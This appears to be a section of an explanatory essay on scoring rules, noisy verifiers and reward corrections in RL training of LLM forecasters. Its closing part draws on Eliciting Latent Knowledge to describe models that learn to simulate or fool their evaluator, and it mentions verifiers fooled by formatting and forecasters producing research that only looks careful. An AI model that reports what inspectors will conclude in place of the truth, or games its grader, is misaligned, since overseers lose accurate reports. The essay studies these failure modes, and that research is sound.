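All strictly proper scoring rules have the same best report, but a model trained on a limited number of questions may not reach it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same 7,076 questions, changing only the scoring rule. The table shows the results on 965 new questions.

| Reward | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Brier penalty | Calibration error | Average length in tokens |
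|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.513 | 0.165 | 4.3% | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.165 | 5.7% | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.168 | 5.4% | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.168 | 4.5% | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.173 | 9.5% | 2,692 |
| No training | −0.559 | 0.186 | 11.0% | 663 |

The two beta rules let the designer choose which probabilities matter most. Beta(8,8) gives the most weight to probabilities near one half, so it penalizes a small inaccuracy at 0.5 about 1,300 times as heavily as the same inaccuracy at 0.1. Only 27% of the training questions resolved yes, and this rule barely rewards a model for distinguishing 5% from 15%. That probably explains why the model's calibration error is about twice as large under Beta(8,8) as under the other rules.

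The other four rules are so close that their order may be due to chance. The main comparison used one training run per rule, although the researchers repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three random seeds. The models also wrote answers of very different lengths, so some used more computation per question than others.

Resolver error should also affect the rules differently. Suppose two attempts report 0.97 and 0.99 for a bridge that did reopen, but the resolver rules that it didn't. Their rewards differ by 1.10 under the logarithmic rule, 27 times the difference between reports of 0.49 and 0.51. They differ by 0.039 under the Brier rule, twice the corresponding difference. A single wrong ruling on a near-certain question therefore pushes the model much harder under the logarithmic rule. These pushes balance out at q over many questions, but they could make training erratic when there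 are only a few thousand. The comparison doesn't test this because it used the same labels throughout.

### Corrections for imperfect verifiers

Developers have a similar problem when they train models to do mathematics. A program called a verifier checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. It may reject a correct answer of 12/36 because the answer key lists 1/3. Language models used as verifiers make the opposite mistake, and some accept wrong answers just because the answers open with a line about solving the problem step by step.

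*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. Here, z is 1 if the verifier accepts an answer, e0 is the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and e1 is the chance that it rejects a right one.

The backward correction replaces z with (z − e0)/(1 − e0 − e1), the unbiased proxy from the section on corrected scores. This value averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The correction requires knowing both error rates, e0 and e1.

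The forward correction requires only the false-negative rate. An accepted answer gets a weight of e1 and a rejected one a weight of e1 − 1, or 0.10 and −0.90 at the bridge rates. A right answer then averages

0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × (−0.90) = 0,

and a wrong one averages

0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × (−0.90) = −0.85.

Right answers still come out ahead, and the false-positive rate affects only the size of the gap.

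The forward correction amounts to subtracting 0.90 from every recorded reward. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average direction of training, and that direction is already right without correction, because a right answer receives 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.05. With constant error rates, the noise makes the average update 15% weaker but doesn't change its direction. Any benefit from the corrections must therefore come from other effects, such as steadier updates or a better balance with the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

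Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction with a rule-based checker. They had a small language model recheck a sample of the checker's rejections, and used the reversals to estimate the false-negative rate during training. The table shows average percentage accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. "Appeals" means the model's reversals changed the rewards but the researchers made no further correction.

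| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. In other experiments, the researchers added artificial errors at rates of 0.10 and 0.20, and both corrections performed almost as well as training with perfect rewards. The backward correction got worse when the researchers overstated the error rates, while the forward correction hardly changed.

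Cai and colleagues also made the false-negative rate depend on how an answer was formatted, 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others. Uncorrected training left the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at 17.6%, worse than no training, while the corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. This is surprising, because neither correction uses the format. The corrected runs may have gained partly from skipping GRPO's usual centring and division by the standard deviation, which Cai and colleagues bypass because, as they point out, it would cancel either correction completely.

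Later evidence is less favourable. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared the forward correction and four other improved algorithms with plain GRPO on data with 50% label noise. None beat plain GRPO, and on the hardest of three tests, training began to collapse after 400 steps. Cai and colleagues assume that each attempt has its own chance of being misjudged, but when an answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct attempt at that problem.

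Forecasting resembles the answer-key case, since every attempt at the bridge question receives the same ruling. A mistake in that ruling can therefore average out only across more questions, not across more attempts at the same one.

### What carries over to probability reports

The surrogate score is a direct counterpart of the backward correction. It should work as a training reward if the algorithm only subtracts the group's average, but this is untested because none of the forecasting models above used a corrected reward.

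The forward correction doesn't carry over from mathematics training to forecasting. Mathematics training only has to give right answers a higher reward than wrong ones, and constant noise preserves that order as long as the false-positive and false-negative rates, e0 + e1, sum to less than 1. A forecaster has to learn a probability, and the estimate depends on both rates. Suppose the resolver enters a 1 on 6% of questions of some kind, with a false-negative rate of 10%. The event's true probability is 6.7% if the false-positive rate is zero and 1.2% if it is 5%.

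*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether noisy rewards change only how fast a model learns or also where it ends up. For right-or-wrong answers with constant error rates, the arithmetic above suggests that noise changes only the speed, as long as the rates add up to less than 1. For probability reports, any noise also changes where the model ends up, except at the fixed point.

Researchers disagree about how widely such corrections apply. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies one to a model that judges from images whether an agent has finished a computer task. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) argues that methods based on error rates between classes suit reasoning tasks poorly, because wrong answers can take endless forms. That objection applies to the short answers that OpenForecaster8B writes, but not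 to yes-or-no forecasts.

A surrogate logarithmic reward would be risky, because models readily learn to exploit loopholes such as the unlimited reward for certainty described earlier. Converted reports are a safer starting point.

### Predicting the event or the evaluator

A distinction close to the one between p and q appears in AI safety research. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical model that predicts what security cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine while something terrible happens. The model may contain information about what is really happening, and the problem is how to get it to output that information.

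An obvious approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault, using answers people write for cases they understand. The reporter could do well by translating the model's internal information into answers, which researchers call direct translation. It could also do well by working out what a person watching the video would conclude, which would make it a "human simulator". The two methods give the same answers in every case that people judge correctly, but differ when the video is misleading.

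A reporter that simulates a person's answers may also be easier to learn than one that directly translates the model's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, in the hope of favouring direct translation. But a simulator could also vary its answers by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers and describing some situation consistent with the video. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, this method is also simpler than translating.

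A forecaster that reports p resembles the translator, and one that reports q resembles the simulator. If the training answers in the vault example are all correct, the translator and the simulator earn the same reward. In forecasting, the training data includes the resolver's mistakes, so predicting the resolver earns more. The difference is only 0.0049 per question in the bridge example, so a model would need many similar questions to learn from it. That may keep models trained on a few thousand varied questions from learning to predict the resolver, but probably not those trained on millions.

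Turtel and colleagues argue that later outcomes reduce the danger. A language model that grades a forecast's reasoning has the same information as the forecaster, so a persuasive argument can mislead it. Their resolver reads news from after the cutoff and never sees the argument. Many questions that are hard to predict are easy to check later. Almost anybody can find out who won an election, for example, and on such questions p and q are nearly equal.

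But waiting doesn't make every question easy to check. An inspector may have to decide whether an AI system has behaved honestly for a year, and could miss the same things at the end of the year as at the beginning. A forecaster trained on the inspector's rulings would learn to predict what inspectors find. It can do well by simulating the inspector, who has taken the place of the human evaluator.

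The risk grows if people use the forecasts to choose between plans. Suppose a city asks a trained model which of two contractors is more likely to reopen a bridge on time. The first has a 0.80 chance of success and the usual error rates apply, so the model reports 0.73. The second has a 0.50 chance, but its press releases are so convincing that the resolver records a reopening 70% of the time when there wasn't one, and misses only 2% of real ones. The model reports 0.84 for the second contractor, so the city picks the one less likely to reopen the bridge on time.

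Some developers have gone back to judging the reasoning. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, object that outcomes arrive slowly and can reward lucky guesses. They had a language model grade each stage of a forecaster's research without knowing the outcome, checking, for example, whether its sources were reliable and whether the evidence justified a change in probability. One version of their model, DeepForecaster-PPO, reached a Brier penalty of 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, compared with 0.162 before this stage of training. The resolver's mistakes can't affect the model in this stage, because it learns from the grader's judgments instead. A forecaster trained this way might learn to write research that only looks careful, although the better scores on recorded outcomes suggest that this one learned more than that.

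Experiments so far show that training models on recorded outcomes improves their predictions of new recorded outcomes, including some from other resolvers. They don't show what a model has learned about cases in which the record is wrong. Developers could test this by planting errors in reliable data, for example by changing 40% of one football team's wins to losses in the training labels. In theory, the probability the model reports for that team winning should then fall to match the false record.

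The developers could then ask the model, without further training, where the team will finish in the league. If that forecast is also too low, the false labels have changed the model's estimate of the team's strength. If it stays accurate, the model has probably learned about the football and the faulty record separately. The developers would then face Christiano and colleagues' problem of getting the model to report what it has learned about the football.
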